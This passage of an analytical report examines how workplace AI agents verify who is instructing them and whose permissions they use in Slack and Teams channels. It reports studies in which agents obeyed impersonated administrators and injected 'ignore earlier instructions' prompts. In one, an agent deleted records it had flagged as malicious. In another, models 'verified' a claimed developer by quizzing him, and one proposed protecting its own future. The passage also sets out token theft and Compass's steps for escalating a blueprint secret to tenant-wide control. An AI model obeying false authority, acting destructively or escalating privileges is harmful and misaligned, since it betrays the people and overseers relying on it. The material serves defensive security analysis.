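| Each agent chose who went next | 82% | 52% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 94% (GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B) |

When a lead agent assigned the steps, no model refused an impersonation attack outright, and very few stopped partway. Most attacks that failed did so because the agents tried to carry out the request but could not. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, this happened in 56% of cases, so the low success rate of attacks against it in that arrangement is weak evidence of its ability to recognise a false claim. The rate was also uncertain, since Kavathekar and colleagues estimated a range of about 19% to 69% when they resampled their results.

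Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high success rates largely to agents giving priority to apparent authorities. Their main results don't establish this, because they don't include the same harmful requests without the claim of authority, which some agents might also have obeyed. The benchmark's direct prompt injections, which told agents to ignore their earlier instructions, succeeded in about 80% of cases in two of the arrangements and 68% in the third. Those attacks used different requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that these agents often obeyed harmful instructions without being told that an administrator had sent them. In one case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

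The team also placed a hostile agent among the others to try to persuade them. This failed in every workplace, with every model and in every arrangement. Agents that readily accepted "the admin" as a reason to act were apparently much harder for a fellow agent to persuade, although the two attacks differed in more than the supposed speaker.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents companies now use. The tests had no chat accounts, so the agents had no user ID to check against the false claim in the text of the request. In #supplier-payments, the closest equivalent would be Omar writing "Dana has asked for this" under his own name. There, a harness could at least identify Omar to Ledger's model as the sender.

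### A test that the model writes and marks itself

Suppose Omar messages Ledger from an unfamiliar account, claims to be Dana and offers to prove it by answering questions. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested a similar approach by telling five models that the user had helped to develop them. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 in their ordinary chat interfaces, and Llama 3.2 on a Windows computer.

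All five initially rejected the claim, and the four chat services explained that a conversation could not establish who the user was. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish one of its original developers from an ordinary user. If the model agreed, they gave it detailed answers prepared elsewhere from public information and general engineering knowledge. Finally, the chat services had to choose a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify". The models never received an employee record, a signed statement or any other outside evidence.

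Claude refused to write the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers could show knowledge, not identity, and returned "Cannot Verify". Qwen and Mistral returned "Verified". Qwen decided that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge and welcomed the user back as a member of the original team. Llama gave no formal verdict but accepted the user as its developer and suggested working together to protect its future.

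The models that were fooled wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and marked the answers themselves. Some questions were about supposedly private matters, such as undisclosed training data, so the models had no record to check the replies against. Abbas and Xu call the result "conversational false authentication", in which a model treats a user as having a privileged role that no trusted system has confirmed. Harder questions would not solve this, because an impostor can get convincing answers from published documents, a colleague or another model.

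In a workplace, the answers may be even easier to find. Ledger might ask the supposed Dana for the amount of last month's largest invoice or the date of a supplier's latest delivery. Omar checks deliveries and reads the same channel, so he could answer both. Agents can also reveal such details to an impostor in earlier replies.

A false belief about the user's identity did not give that user more access in these tests, so it would be wrong to describe the experiment as a break-in. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status changed what the user could see or do, both said it did not, and reported no extra tools, no access to private systems and no relaxed safety rules. This was the models' own account of their behaviour, and the researchers did not observe them using tools based on the verdict.

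After Llama accepted the user as its developer, it claimed to see details of its own settings and the computers it ran on. Some of these claims were inconsistent with the Windows machine it was running on, and the researchers could not confirm others. They classed the claims as unsupported, not as leaked secrets. When they asked for specific sensitive information, such as passwords for other services (API keys) or internal network addresses, Llama still refused.

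The danger is that a harness might turn the model's belief into a permission. For example, it could save a summary of the conversation that includes "role: developer, status: verified". In a later session, the model or another program might treat this note as fact and approve a request because of it. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but to prevent it they propose that text from a user or a model must never create or change a record of who someone is. The record should state who confirmed the role, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, and only an outside identity system should be able to fill in the first two.

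The experiment reports only one sequence per model, so it doesn't give a success rate. Different wording of the claim or answers might have changed a model's verdict. If the harness identified the user before the conversation started, the quiz would be unnecessary, because the user's answers would have no effect on their access.

### A real token in the wrong hands

Even a harness that checks the correct ID can be fooled if an attacker steals the credential for that ID. In February 2026, soon after Moltbook launched, the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 1.5 million tokens belonging to agents on the site. Anyone who copied a token could have posted as the agent it belonged to. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing about the problem.

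Moltbook used these tokens to identify which account was posting, so an impostor with one could post from the agent's real account without needing to imitate its name or writing style. Other agents that checked the account's ID would find nothing wrong.

The same could happen on Slack. If someone stole Triage's token and used it to tell Ledger that an invoice was ready to pay, Ledger's harness would receive a correctly signed event with Triage's real ID. A company can make theft less useful by restricting the token to approved network addresses, and can revoke the token once someone notices the theft. Credentials that tie each request to a secret key held by the agent also help, unless the thief has taken the key too.

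The harness can still limit the damage by requiring more than a correct ID. Before paying a new bank account, for example, it might require Dana to approve the change in the company's payment system. An attacker with only Triage's token would then have to get past a separate login. Asking Triage to confirm its own message in Slack would repeat the mistake Doug and Mira made with Andy.

### What code can and cannot check

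Ordinary code handles a narrow identity check better than a model does. It can compare the sender's ID with Dana's the same way in every channel, however urgent or friendly the message sounds. If OpenClaw had compared the sender's ID with a stored copy of Chris's before each of Ash's privileged actions, the impersonation of Chris would have failed in the private channel as well as the shared one.

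But the check has to cover every way of sending the agent information. Slack users can do this through buttons and forms as well as messages. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could accept some of these actions before it had fully checked the sender. A workspace member who was not allowed to instruct the agent could therefore add text to an active session. The flaw did not let in outsiders or by itself give anyone greater control of the computer. A company that tested its allowlist only with typed messages would have missed the flaw.

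A harness can also check the right person and then give the model someone else's words. For example, Omar, who is not on Ledger's allowlist, writes in a thread that a supplier has changed its bank details. Dana, who is on the list, replies, "Ledger, can you deal with this?" The harness correctly accepts Dana's message, but Ledger needs the rest of the thread to understand it, including what Omar wrote.

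According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2 did not apply the allowlist to earlier messages in a Slack thread. An unlisted person could therefore get text to the model once a listed person replied. The flaw received a low severity score of 2.3. The attacker needed someone else to bring the agent into the conversation, though that may not take long in a busy channel.

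Removing every message from unlisted people would close this route, but the agent might then be unable to follow the discussion. The harness could instead label each of those messages with its author, pass them on, and check any resulting action against Dana's permissions. The model might still act on Omar's false bank details, because Dana's request is real. An ID check also wouldn't stop an agent from acting on misleading text in a web page or shared document. Ash, for example, followed rules in a file that an outsider could edit.

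Someone also has to keep the list of IDs up to date, because Dana may get a new account after a company merger or lose access to her old one. An attacker who cannot fool the code might email an administrator, claim to be Dana and ask for a new ID to be added. The company needs a reliable way to check that request outside the chat service. It should also prevent Ledger from editing the list. Otherwise, an impostor could persuade Ledger to add the impostor's own ID, and the code would accept every later message from that account.

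## Whose permissions should an agent use in a shared channel?

Suppose Ledger's harness has compared the IDs and confirmed that a question in #supplier-payments came from Omar's account. It still has to determine which company records Ledger may use to answer him. Omar can open some of them himself, Ledger may be able to open others through its own accounts, and Dana will read the reply too. Companies that sell workplace agents handle this in different ways.

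### Four rules and ten documents

Let P(u) be the set of documents user u may read, G(c) the set the company has granted to the agent in channel c, and M(c) the set of the channel's members. For two sets of documents A and B, A ∩ B is the set of documents in both.

Suppose there are ten documents and a channel with two members, Dana and Omar. Dana may read documents 1 to 8, Omar may read 1 to 3, and the channel grant covers 1 to 6. For each of four rules, the table shows how many documents Ledger could draw on, and how many of those Omar isn't allowed to read but could learn about from a public reply to Dana.

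| Rule | Ledger may use | Dana asks | Omar asks | New to Omar in a reply to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | P(u) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Channel | G(c) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined | P(u) ∩ G(c) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Audience | G(c) ∩ P(m) for every m in M(c) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the requester rule, Ledger can use everything Dana may read when it answers her, including two documents outside the channel grant. If it answers her in the channel, Omar could learn what is in documents 4 to 8.

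The channel rule gives Omar and Dana the same access through Ledger. Omar gains access to documents 4, 5 and 6 by asking Ledger, while Dana can't reach 7 and 8 through it. The rule also depends entirely on whoever sets the grant. If an administrator added document 9 to the grant by mistake, both of them could use it through Ledger, although neither is allowed to read it.

The combined rule would catch that mistake and stop Omar from getting documents 4 to 6 by asking Ledger for them. He can still read about them when Ledger replies to Dana, because the rule limits what Ledger fetches but doesn't limit who sees the answer.

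Only the audience rule prevents that. It lets the agent use a document only if every channel member may read it, so a reply can't reveal a document to anyone then in the channel who isn't allowed to see it. As a result, Dana loses half the channel grant. If a trainee who may read only document 1 joined, the agent could use only that document, whoever asked.

### What the example leaves out

These counts are upper limits. If Ledger answers Dana from document 2, Omar learns nothing new under any rule. The counts also treat each document as either revealed or not, but a total that Ledger calculates from eight invoices reveals a little about each.

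The first three rules work for actions such as payments much as they do for reading documents, but the audience rule makes little sense for actions. It would stop Ledger from paying anyone while Omar, who can't pay suppliers, was in the channel.

Some tasks, such as a nightly reconciliation of the accounts by Ledger, have no requester, so P(u) is undefined. The harness could use the permissions of whoever set up the task, but that person may since have changed jobs or left. Agents also start work on their own. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, Claude reads one engineer's hypothesis and another's evidence and begins an investigation, although neither engineer mentioned Claude.

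### Giving the access to the channel

Claude Tag follows the channel rule in Slack channels. Anthropic considered having Claude act as the user but rejected this for two reasons. First, agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Second, several people may be directing the agent at once. When three engineers and a product manager debug a problem together, for example, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones.

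Claude therefore has its own accounts. It posts as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App and queries a data warehouse through a service account. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that because Claude uses no personal credentials, a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents". An administrator can also cut off Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity, without searching through dozens of employees' accounts.

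Administrators assemble the grant from bundles, which are named sets of credentials, code repositories and instructions. According to Anthropic, a bundle can apply to all of a company's Slack, to one workspace or to one channel, and a channel receives everything from the levels above it as well as its own. With ∪ for everything in either set:

G(c) = G(all of Slack) ∪ G(workspace) ∪ G(channel's own additions)

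If #supplier-payments used Claude Tag, it might inherit access to the company wiki from its workspace and have its own bundle for the invoice system. Removing that bundle wouldn't affect access to the wiki. An administrator can restrict an inherited connection by attaching a more limited credential for the same service to the channel, because Claude uses the credential from the narrowest level. If the service rejects that credential, Claude doesn't try the broader one.

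A bundle can also apply to channels by name. For example, a company might attach its incident-response tools to every channel whose name begins with "inc-". Anyone who can rename a channel could then give it those tools, so Anthropic advises against putting powerful credentials in bundles that apply this way.

Claude's model never receives the credentials themselves. Each Slack thread's work runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most requests to outside systems leave it through a gateway called Agent Proxy. Anthropic describes three outcomes:

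- If an administrator's rule supplies a credential for the destination, the proxy takes it from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request.
- If the rules allow the destination without a credential, the proxy forwards the request as it is.
- If no rule allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request.

Claude never has the key, so a prompt injection can't make Claude reveal it, but could still make Claude use it, and the proxy does little to limit which records come back. According to Anthropic, a connector (a link to an outside service) can reach whatever its account can reach. Administrators can restrict which web paths and types of request Claude may use, but to limit it to three folders, for example, they have to share only those folders with its account. They should also create a dedicated account for each service, because if an administrator connected a personal login,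 everyone in the channel could use that administrator's access.

When someone with a linked Claude account messages Claude privately, Anthropic instead runs the session with that person's own connectors and permissions. This fits the four rules well, because only the person whose permissions were used reads the answer. Group messages use Claude's service accounts, as channels do.

### Channel membership as a permission

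The most detailed outside account of this design is *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack and how to configure it* (2026), by the security company Tenable. Tenable found no mapping from the person who mentions Claude to that person's permissions in the connected service. By contrast, Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub credentials, so two people who type the same command can see different results.

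Channel membership therefore becomes part of a company's access control. People join channels to follow a project or because a colleague invited them, and few think of membership as permission to query the data warehouse. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel. Anthropic warns that the policy on who may join such a channel effectively controls access to whatever the bundle grants.

Tenable reported its findings to Anthropic on 30 June 2026, and Anthropic replied a little over two hours later with a detailed explanation of the access model. On 2 July, Anthropic confirmed that it had passed Tenable's feedback on setup and documentation to the product team. So both companies treated the behaviour as a design that administrators need to understand, and Tenable's advice is mostly about configuration. It recommends keeping bundles small, reviewing bundles and membership together,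 and limiting who can invite people.

Tenable also notes, in the design's favour, that people can't bring their own privileges when they act through Claude. If Dana is allowed to change records in twelve systems but the channel grant covers only one, nobody can trick Claude into changing records in the other eleven during her request.

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, is more critical. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the article, but Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents. He calls the central problem "authorization laundering", in which someone who can't open a code repository asks Claude to read it, and the request succeeds because the channel has access. In his example, a product manager triggers the rollback of a software release, which the manager could not have done directly.

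Borah calls this the confused deputy problem, but the comparison holds only in some cases. Nobody at Tymshare meant users to overwrite the billing records, but Anthropic says openly that a member without access to a repository can have Claude read it if the channel grant allows it. If an administrator has decided that everyone in a channel may use a repository, Claude is carrying out that decision. The comparison fits better if the administrator attached the repository a year ago for four engineers and forty people have joined the channel since.

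Anthropic's remedy is to limit each channel's grant to what its "least-privileged member" can access. In #supplier-payments, that would cut the grant to documents 1 to 3, and the channel rule would give the same result as the audience rule. But an administrator would have to revisit the grant whenever someone joined or lost access to something. A channel may also have no least-privileged member. If a lawyer who may read only documents 3 and 9 joined #supplier-payments, neither the lawyer's permissions nor Omar's would include all of the other's, and only document 3 would be safe to grant.

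The same Anthropic post reports that the teams who get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and reduce it later. Borah objects that this increases the damage one mistake can do. Anthropic does recommend starting in a few channels and extending access one grant at a time, but generous access across systems is hard to reconcile with a grant that suits the channel's least-privileged member.

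Anthropic also lets companies on its Enterprise plan restrict who may instruct Claude. According to Anthropic, if Omar's role excluded him, Claude would not act on his messages, though it could still read his replies in a thread as background. This would stop Omar from reaching documents 4 to 6 by asking Claude himself, but he could still read Claude's answers to Dana. Everyone permitted to instruct Claude would still have the same access.

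### Has the check on the requester arrived?

In June, Anthropic announced plans for an "identity-aware overlay" that would apply the combined rule, so Claude would act only if both the channel grant and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Borah's article listed the overlay as unreleased in August.

It appears not to have shipped since. Anthropic's current documentation, which covers features added in late September, still says that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". The documentation on personal connectors confirms that if a channel's connector can open a document, Claude can summarise it in the channel for someone whose account can't.

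Anthropic has instead added a way for people to bring their own access into a channel. In July, Anthropic still ruled out any use of personal connectors there. *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on the product by a writer named Sébastien, dates the change to 24 September 2026. If Dana now asks Claude to find a free half-hour in her calendar, the following happens:

1. Claude shows her a prompt in the thread, which nobody else can see, asking whether it may use her connectors.
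2. She can refuse, allow the work, or allow it on condition that she reviews every result.
3. Claude reads the calendar with her permissions and records the work under her name.
4. If she chose to review the results, Claude posts the free slot only after she approves it.

If Omar posts the same request, Claude can offer to use his calendar but not Dana's. Scheduled tasks and work that Claude starts on its own never use personal connectors.

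Personal connectors widen access by making P(u) ∪ G(c) available for a request, whereas the overlay would narrow it. Dana could again draw on all eight of her documents, and Omar would keep the six in the channel grant instead of the three the overlay would leave him. A public reply to Dana could again reveal five documents that Omar isn't allowed to read.

The June argument about side doors therefore no longer fully holds. Omar still can't use Dana's connectors, but information from her private documents can reach him through a reply. If she didn't ask to review everything, Claude screens each result for sensitive material such as passwords, pay, health information and unannounced plans, and holds back what it flags. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee". It doesn't check whether other people in the channel have the same access, so an ordinary-looking delivery schedule from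 document 7 might pass.

Companies on the Enterprise plan can require review of every result. No setting turns personal connectors off in channels for a whole organisation, so a company that wants to keep a service out of its channels has to restrict the connector itself.

### Acting as the person who asked

Holly Girouard of Keycard, which sells software for controlling agents' access, assumes in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* that somebody will eventually fool the model. Her company's demonstration agent reads up to 200 earlier messages from a thread, and anyone in the channel could have hidden an instruction in them. If each request carries only the requester's permissions, an agent that follows such an instruction can still reach only what that person could already see.

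She contrasts this with a customer that runs nearly a thousand agents of its own, each using one fixed token for all users. One agent worked, so the company kept copying the pattern. To change it now, the company would have to find every shared credential and rework every path a request can take.

In Keycard's design, Dana first links her Slack ID to a Keycard account. When she asks the agent for something, its software requests a separate short-lived credential for each system before the model starts work. Keycard considers the agent, the person and the system together before issuing each credential. The software then gives the model only the tools for which it obtained a credential, so the model could have the payment tool when Dana asks a question but not when Omar asks the same agent the same question.

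Keycard applies the same check to approvals. One of Girouard's colleagues clicked a button to approve the deletion of an entry in Linear, a service for tracking work. Keycard refused because he didn't have permission to delete it. Without that check, anyone in a channel could approve a destructive action that somebody else had requested.

PromptQL, which sells a Slack agent that works on company data, takes a stricter position and recommends that a bot use its own identity only to receive events and post replies, never to read or change data. It says an unrecognised person should get no access, rather than a default level. PromptQL also wants the data systems and tools to enforce the limits, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt. Its guide suggests testing the bot by asking it the same question as someone with high access, someone with low access and an unknown user, then comparing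 each answer with what that person can see in the original system.

PromptQL supports its case with an IBM report on data breaches, in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of their AI models or applications. Of those, 97% had inadequate controls on access to AI. The figures suggest that access controls matter, but they don't compare shared credentials with individual ones, and a well-configured channel grant is also an access control.

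The requester rule limits a prompt injection only if the requester has less access than the agent would otherwise have. Suppose Omar hides an instruction in a thread telling Ledger to gather every document it can and post a summary. If Dana then asks an innocent question, Ledger could draw on eight documents under the requester rule and six under the channel rule. Omar would do better to wait for the most senior person in the channel to ask Ledger something than to ask himself. Girouard compares against an agent that can reach everyone's records, and her argument is sound for that comparison. The combined rule never allows more access than either of the other two.

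Delegated access also takes work to maintain. Each person has to authorise each service, so a team of 40 using six services could need 240 authorisations, compared with six for a shared identity. For a service without individual accounts, somebody has to keep a separate list of who may use it.

The connection between a person's Slack account and their other accounts is also a new target. An early version of Keycard's agent put the Slack ID in its sign-in link without a signature. Omar could have put his own ID in a link to the agent's real web address and sent it to Dana. If she had logged in, her access would have been attached to his Slack account, and the records would have attributed his later actions to her. Keycard now signs the whole request.

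Neither vendor claims that acting as the requester makes a public reply safe. PromptQL says that sensitive questions belong in a private bot or a direct message. Girouard concedes that when an agent works for everyone in a channel, its own identity is "usually the right principal". Her recommendation to use the requester's access is strongest for an agent that works for one person at a time, even if that person asks in a channel.

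### An agent with its own user account

Microsoft Agent 365, a service for managing agents in Microsoft's workplace software, allows both approaches and adds another. Microsoft distinguishes three access patterns:

- **On behalf of a user.** The agent has delegated access for the duration of a request.
- **As an application.** The agent has the permissions that the company assigned to the app.
- **With its own user identity.** The agent has something like an employee's account, and its access persists and accumulates.

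An agent with its own user identity can join a Teams conversation, receive email and open shared files much as a colleague would. People already know how to share a document with a colleague, so they can give the agent what it needs without asking an administrator to build a bundle of permissions. The company's existing policies also apply to the agent, including rules on when an account may sign in, sensitivity labels on documents, and information barriers, which keep certain groups in a company from communicating.

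This resembles the channel rule, except that the permissions belong to the agent and can expand whenever somebody shares a file. Suppose Dana forwards document 8 to such an agent while preparing a budget. A month later, Omar asks the agent about supplier costs in #supplier-payments, and it may answer from that document. No administrator decided to give the channel access to document 8, and Dana may not have realised that forwarding it would do so.

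Microsoft itself warns that such agents may have access to content that some participants aren't authorised to see, and that anyone who can interact with them might receive answers "based on the agent's full access—unless guardrails are in place". The guardrails vary by agent. For its Sales Development Agent, Microsoft removes unrelated or sensitive deal information before the model sees it, so the model can't leak it to a customer. Microsoft says its other agents "attempt to enforce access checks at runtime". For other companies' agents, it supplies identities, policies and sensitivity labels but doesn't control how the agents behave at runtime. An organisation's IT staff can block an agent that lacks the required controls.

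These details come from Microsoft's May 2026 preview, in which the company advised customers to start with material they could share publicly.

### Limiting answers to what the audience may read

Microsoft has gone further with the Teams Channel Agent, an assistant named after its channel that answers questions using the channel's messages, files and meetings. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the agent uses a file only if the requester has permission to open it. If other people in the conversation lack access to the file, or the agent can't tell whether they have it, the agent asks the requester whether to share the answer.

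In #supplier-payments, Dana would therefore see an answer based on document 5 before Omar did and could keep it from him. This check is weaker than the audience rule because it relies on her judgement, but it lets her use the document. It covers files better than other sources. The agent automatically adds a meeting summary to its knowledge unless someone rejects it within 24 hours. It can then use the summary to help any member of the channel, including people who had no access to the transcript. Microsoft also warns that the agent may gather context that crosses information barriers.

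The rules for guests are much stricter. When Microsoft (2025) announced the agent, it said the agent would not work in channels with guests or external users. The setup guide still listed external users as a limitation in April 2026, and Microsoft still described the agent as a public preview in August. The restriction may have changed since April.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* reported in January that the agent declines everyone's questions if a channel has even one outside member. The site called the block "just silly", since the companies most likely to pay for the agent are also likely to have guests in their channels. If Omar were a guest, Dana couldn't use the agent even for documents 1 to 3, which both of them may read. The refusal protects the other documents, but it's much blunter than the audience rule.

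Claude Tag is also off by default in channels with guests, though administrators can choose a "Channel only" setting. Claude then loses everything the channel inherited and keeps only what an administrator attached to the channel itself. It also stops searching the rest of the workspace, because the results could include messages the guest can't see. If a guest joins during a conversation, Claude restarts the conversation with the reduced access when a member next writes. Slack generally doesn't let guests use agents, but under this setting Claude answers guests who mention it, so Omar might not need a full member's account.

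These measures separate members from guests but ignore differences among members. A full audience check would compare each document with the permissions of everyone in the channel. Girouard says that Keycard hasn't built one, and that she has never seen a vendor demonstrate one while people join and leave. She suggests that if anyone in the channel fails the check, the agent should send the answer privately to the requester. In the ten-document example, Ledger could fetch documents under the combined rule, post answers based on documents 1 to 3 in the channel and send Dana the rest in a direct message. Dana could then use all six documents without Omar learning anything new.

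Even this would prevent disclosure only to people who are in the channel when the agent replies. If Ledger posts an answer on Monday and the trainee joins on Friday, the trainee can scroll back and read it. The company would have to hide old replies from new members, keep sensitive answers out of the channel, or accept that new members can read them.

### Who decides what Omar may learn?

The parties mostly agree, more than their articles suggest. Anthropic uses the requester's permissions in private messages and plans to add them as a check in channels. Girouard wants every agent to have its own identity for work that nobody is waiting for. Tenable recommends individual access where the task allows it and accepts a shared identity for long-running jobs. Only PromptQL disagrees, and its rule that a bot may never read data under its own identity would prevent Ledger from reconciling the accounts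 overnight.

Anthropic and Borah disagree about who can authorize Omar to learn what is in document 5. The finance team that runs the invoice system decided that he may not open it. Under the channel rule, the administrator who attaches that system to #supplier-payments can in effect overrule the finance team for everyone in the channel. Anthropic considers this a legitimate decision about what a team needs. Borah thinks the permissions in the original system should still count, whatever the channel grant allows.

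The finance team may also be unable to enforce its own decision. When Claude connects to some cloud systems and gateways, it presents a signed token that identifies the company and the channel's agent. Anthropic says the token contains no information about the person behind the request. The invoice system could therefore accept requests from one channel and reject them from another, but it couldn't accept Dana's request and reject Omar's in the same channel. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control*, from another identity software vendor, argues that a token should also show who delegated the task, so that the receiving system can decide whether to allow it.

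All of these arguments rest on design and examples, and neither Anthropic nor its critics report how often a channel grant exposes something it shouldn't, or how often individual permissions stop an agent from finishing useful work. The choice is easier for payments than for documents. The combined rule would hold Ledger to both what the company allows in the channel and Dana's £20,000 limit, and Omar's presence would not restrict her.

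## What access do agents inherit from existing company systems?

Suppose the company adopts the channel rule for #supplier-payments, and an administrator decides that Ledger needs only the invoice system. Ledger may still have access to much more. It has the Slack scopes that somebody approved when installing its app. Its account may belong to a directory group, a named list of accounts that receive access together. The template the administrator used to create it may have included other permissions, and colleagues can share files with it. If Ledger works through an employee's account, it may also be able to use every service that employee has connected. The people who granted this access may have done so for other purposes, and may not have known about each other's grants.

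Microsoft Entra Agent ID is the most fully documented case. It adds accounts designed for AI agents to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service. Entra ID holds the accounts of a company's staff and software, and issues the tokens they use to reach other systems. Each organisation has its own separate area within Entra ID, which Microsoft calls a tenant.

### The blueprint, the agent identity and the user account

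Each agent starts from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint creates one or more agent identities, which are the accounts that individual agents use. An agent identity can also have a paired user account for systems that only accept users.

| | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Holds the secrets or certificates for all its agents | Holds grants that its agents can inherit |
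| Agent identity | None of its own | Inherits from the blueprint and can receive its own |
| User account (optional, at most one per agent identity) | No password or passkey | Can receive access much as an employee does, including through groups |

Strictly, a company's grants belong to the blueprint principal, an object that represents the blueprint inside that company's tenant.

If Ledger were built this way, it would reach the invoice system as follows:

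1. Ledger's software uses the blueprint's credential to ask Entra for an exchange token for Ledger's agent identity.
2. It presents the exchange token and receives an access token for the invoice system, with Ledger's permissions.
3. If the system accepts only users, the software uses a token issued to the agent identity to act as the paired user account.

Ledger has no password to guess, but anyone who steals the blueprint's secret can act as Ledger and as every other agent from the same blueprint.

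Microsoft advises companies to create a user account for an agent only when the agent needs to act as a user. Such an agent can receive email and shared files and appear in the organisation chart, according to *Agent 365 Identity*, a Microsoft page about the preview version.

### How permissions pass down

An agent inherits a permission if two conditions hold. The blueprint's developer must have marked the service as inheritable, and an administrator must have granted the permission to the blueprint in the company's tenant. For an agent *a*, let D(a) be the permissions that administrators granted to it directly, B those they granted to its blueprint, and I those that the blueprint allows its agents to inherit. Then:

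Effective permissions of *a* = D(a) ∪ (B ∩ I)

Suppose Ledger and Triage come from the same "finance agent" blueprint. Ledger has to match invoices with contracts, so an administrator grants the blueprint permission to read files across the company. Triage only assigns work, but it now has the same permission. Any agent the company later makes from that blueprint will also have it, because Microsoft applies inherited grants to "all present and future agent identities".

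The administrator could easily miss this, because inherited permissions don't appear on an agent's entry in the Entra admin centre or in the data programs can look up about it. They appear only in the tokens the agent receives when it runs. To find out what Triage can do, the administrator would have to work out B ∩ I from the blueprint's settings and grants.

The approval screen may not help either. A developer normally declares in advance which permissions an agent needs, and administrators review that list. But the software can later request a permission that wasn't on the list. If an administrator approves it and the service is inheritable, every agent created from the blueprint receives it.

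How much an agent inherits depends on how the developer set up its blueprint. With the "all allowed" setting, an agent inherits every permission the blueprint has for a service, including any that administrators grant later. Microsoft advises administrators to start with a list of individually named permissions instead, but its page explaining inheritance lists only all or none as options for each service. Compass Security, which tested Agent ID, describes both a named permission and "all allowed" as options. A company should check what its own version supports before relying on a list of named permissions.

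### Access through a group

Group membership can give an agent access that nobody granted it by name. Suppose someone adds Ledger's user account to the finance group so that it receives meeting invitations. If the group can also open the payroll folder, Ledger can too. Whoever gave the group access to payroll may have done so years earlier, when all its members were people.

A dynamic group automatically adds every account that matches a rule, such as having "Finance" as its department. If an administrator set Ledger's department to "Finance" to make the organisation chart look right, Ledger could also gain the group's access.

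Microsoft's documentation conflicts on whether agents' user accounts can join dynamic groups. Its main page on these accounts says they can join groups, "including dynamic groups", and inherit the groups' permissions. But its FAQ says dynamic membership rules don't support targeting these accounts, and recommends adding them to groups by hand. Both statements could be true if a rule can't select agents specifically but a rule that selects everyone in a department still includes them. A company could check this in its own tenant with a test agent account and a dynamic group that grants no sensitive access.

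An agent that inherits access doesn't necessarily inherit the sign-in restrictions that apply to human users. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an unofficial website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sign-in policy that covers all users or a particular group doesn't cover agents' user accounts. Administrators have to select agents separately. Ledger might therefore get access to payroll through the finance group without being subject to the rule that the group's human members may open payroll only from company laptops.

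### What Microsoft blocks

Agents can't hold the most powerful roles in Entra, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Their user accounts also can't join groups that carry Entra roles. Microsoft explains that many of these powers "assume a human administrator with careful intent", and that an agent could misuse them quickly and at scale.

Microsoft also blocks some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read and change data in its services. For example, an agent can have permission to read every employee's profile but not to change every employee's account.

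Agents can still hold more than 80 other roles, including those for administering the company's email, SharePoint file sites and Teams. Microsoft originally barred agents from custom roles, which a company defines for itself, but has since dropped that restriction, according to the same tracker.

### What a compromised blueprint exposes

In June 2026, Compass published the results of about two weeks of testing in which it tried to give agent identities 1,041 permissions from 79 services. Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%, and allowed 944. Compass classed six of the permitted Graph permissions as dangerous.

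An agent could do much the same damage with some allowed permissions as with blocked ones. Entra blocks agents from getting `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which would let them manage all of a company's applications, but allows `Application.ReadUpdate.All`. An agent with that permission can add a credential to an existing application, and whoever has the credential can act as the application. Compass also found no restrictions on the roles an agent could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

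Compass ran roughly 460 further tests to find out who could change a blueprint or its agents. Only 60 of the attempted actions succeeded, but some of those gave control of the blueprint's credentials. A blueprint's owner and anyone with the AI Administrator role could carry out every action that Compass tested on it. Microsoft lists AI Administrator among the roles that agents may hold. If the role works the same way for agents, an agent that holds it could take over other agents.

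In one demonstration, Compass showed how an attacker could turn ownership of a blueprint into control of a whole tenant:

1. The attacker takes over the account of the blueprint's owner.
2. The attacker adds a new secret to the blueprint.
3. With that secret, the attacker gets a token for one of the blueprint's agents, which has permission to assign roles.
4. The attacker uses the token to make the owner's account a Global Administrator.

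Microsoft's rule prevented the agent from holding the Global Administrator role but still allowed it to give the role to a person. The attack required an administrator to have given the agent a dangerous permission. If the blueprint produced only Ledger and Triage, the attacker would get access to whatever those two could reach, which might still be enough to pay a false invoice.

An attacker with the blueprint's secret can also create new agents. Compass found that a blueprint could always do this, and that the new agents received any inheritable permissions the company had already granted. Even if the company disabled Ledger, the attacker could create another agent with Ledger's inherited access.

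The secret may also be outside the company's control, because a supplier can offer one blueprint to many customers and keep the blueprint's credential in its own tenant. Anyone who stole that credential could create agents in the tenants of customers that had approved the blueprint. An attacker could also get in without stealing anything, by publishing a blueprint and tricking an administrator into approving it, which Compass also demonstrated.

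Compass's figures cover what Entra allows, not how often companies give real agents too much access. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the permissions each agent holds with those it uses, across a sample of working agents from several companies. Even then, some unused permissions might be for rare but legitimate tasks, such as closing the accounts at year-end.

### Access that outlives its purpose

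An agent's access can become too broad even if every grant made sense at the time. Suppose colleagues give Ledger's user account access to ten files a month, and Ledger needs each file for one month. If nobody revokes that access, Ledger can open 120 files after a year but needs only about ten. No administrator would have been asked to approve access to the other 110 as a group.

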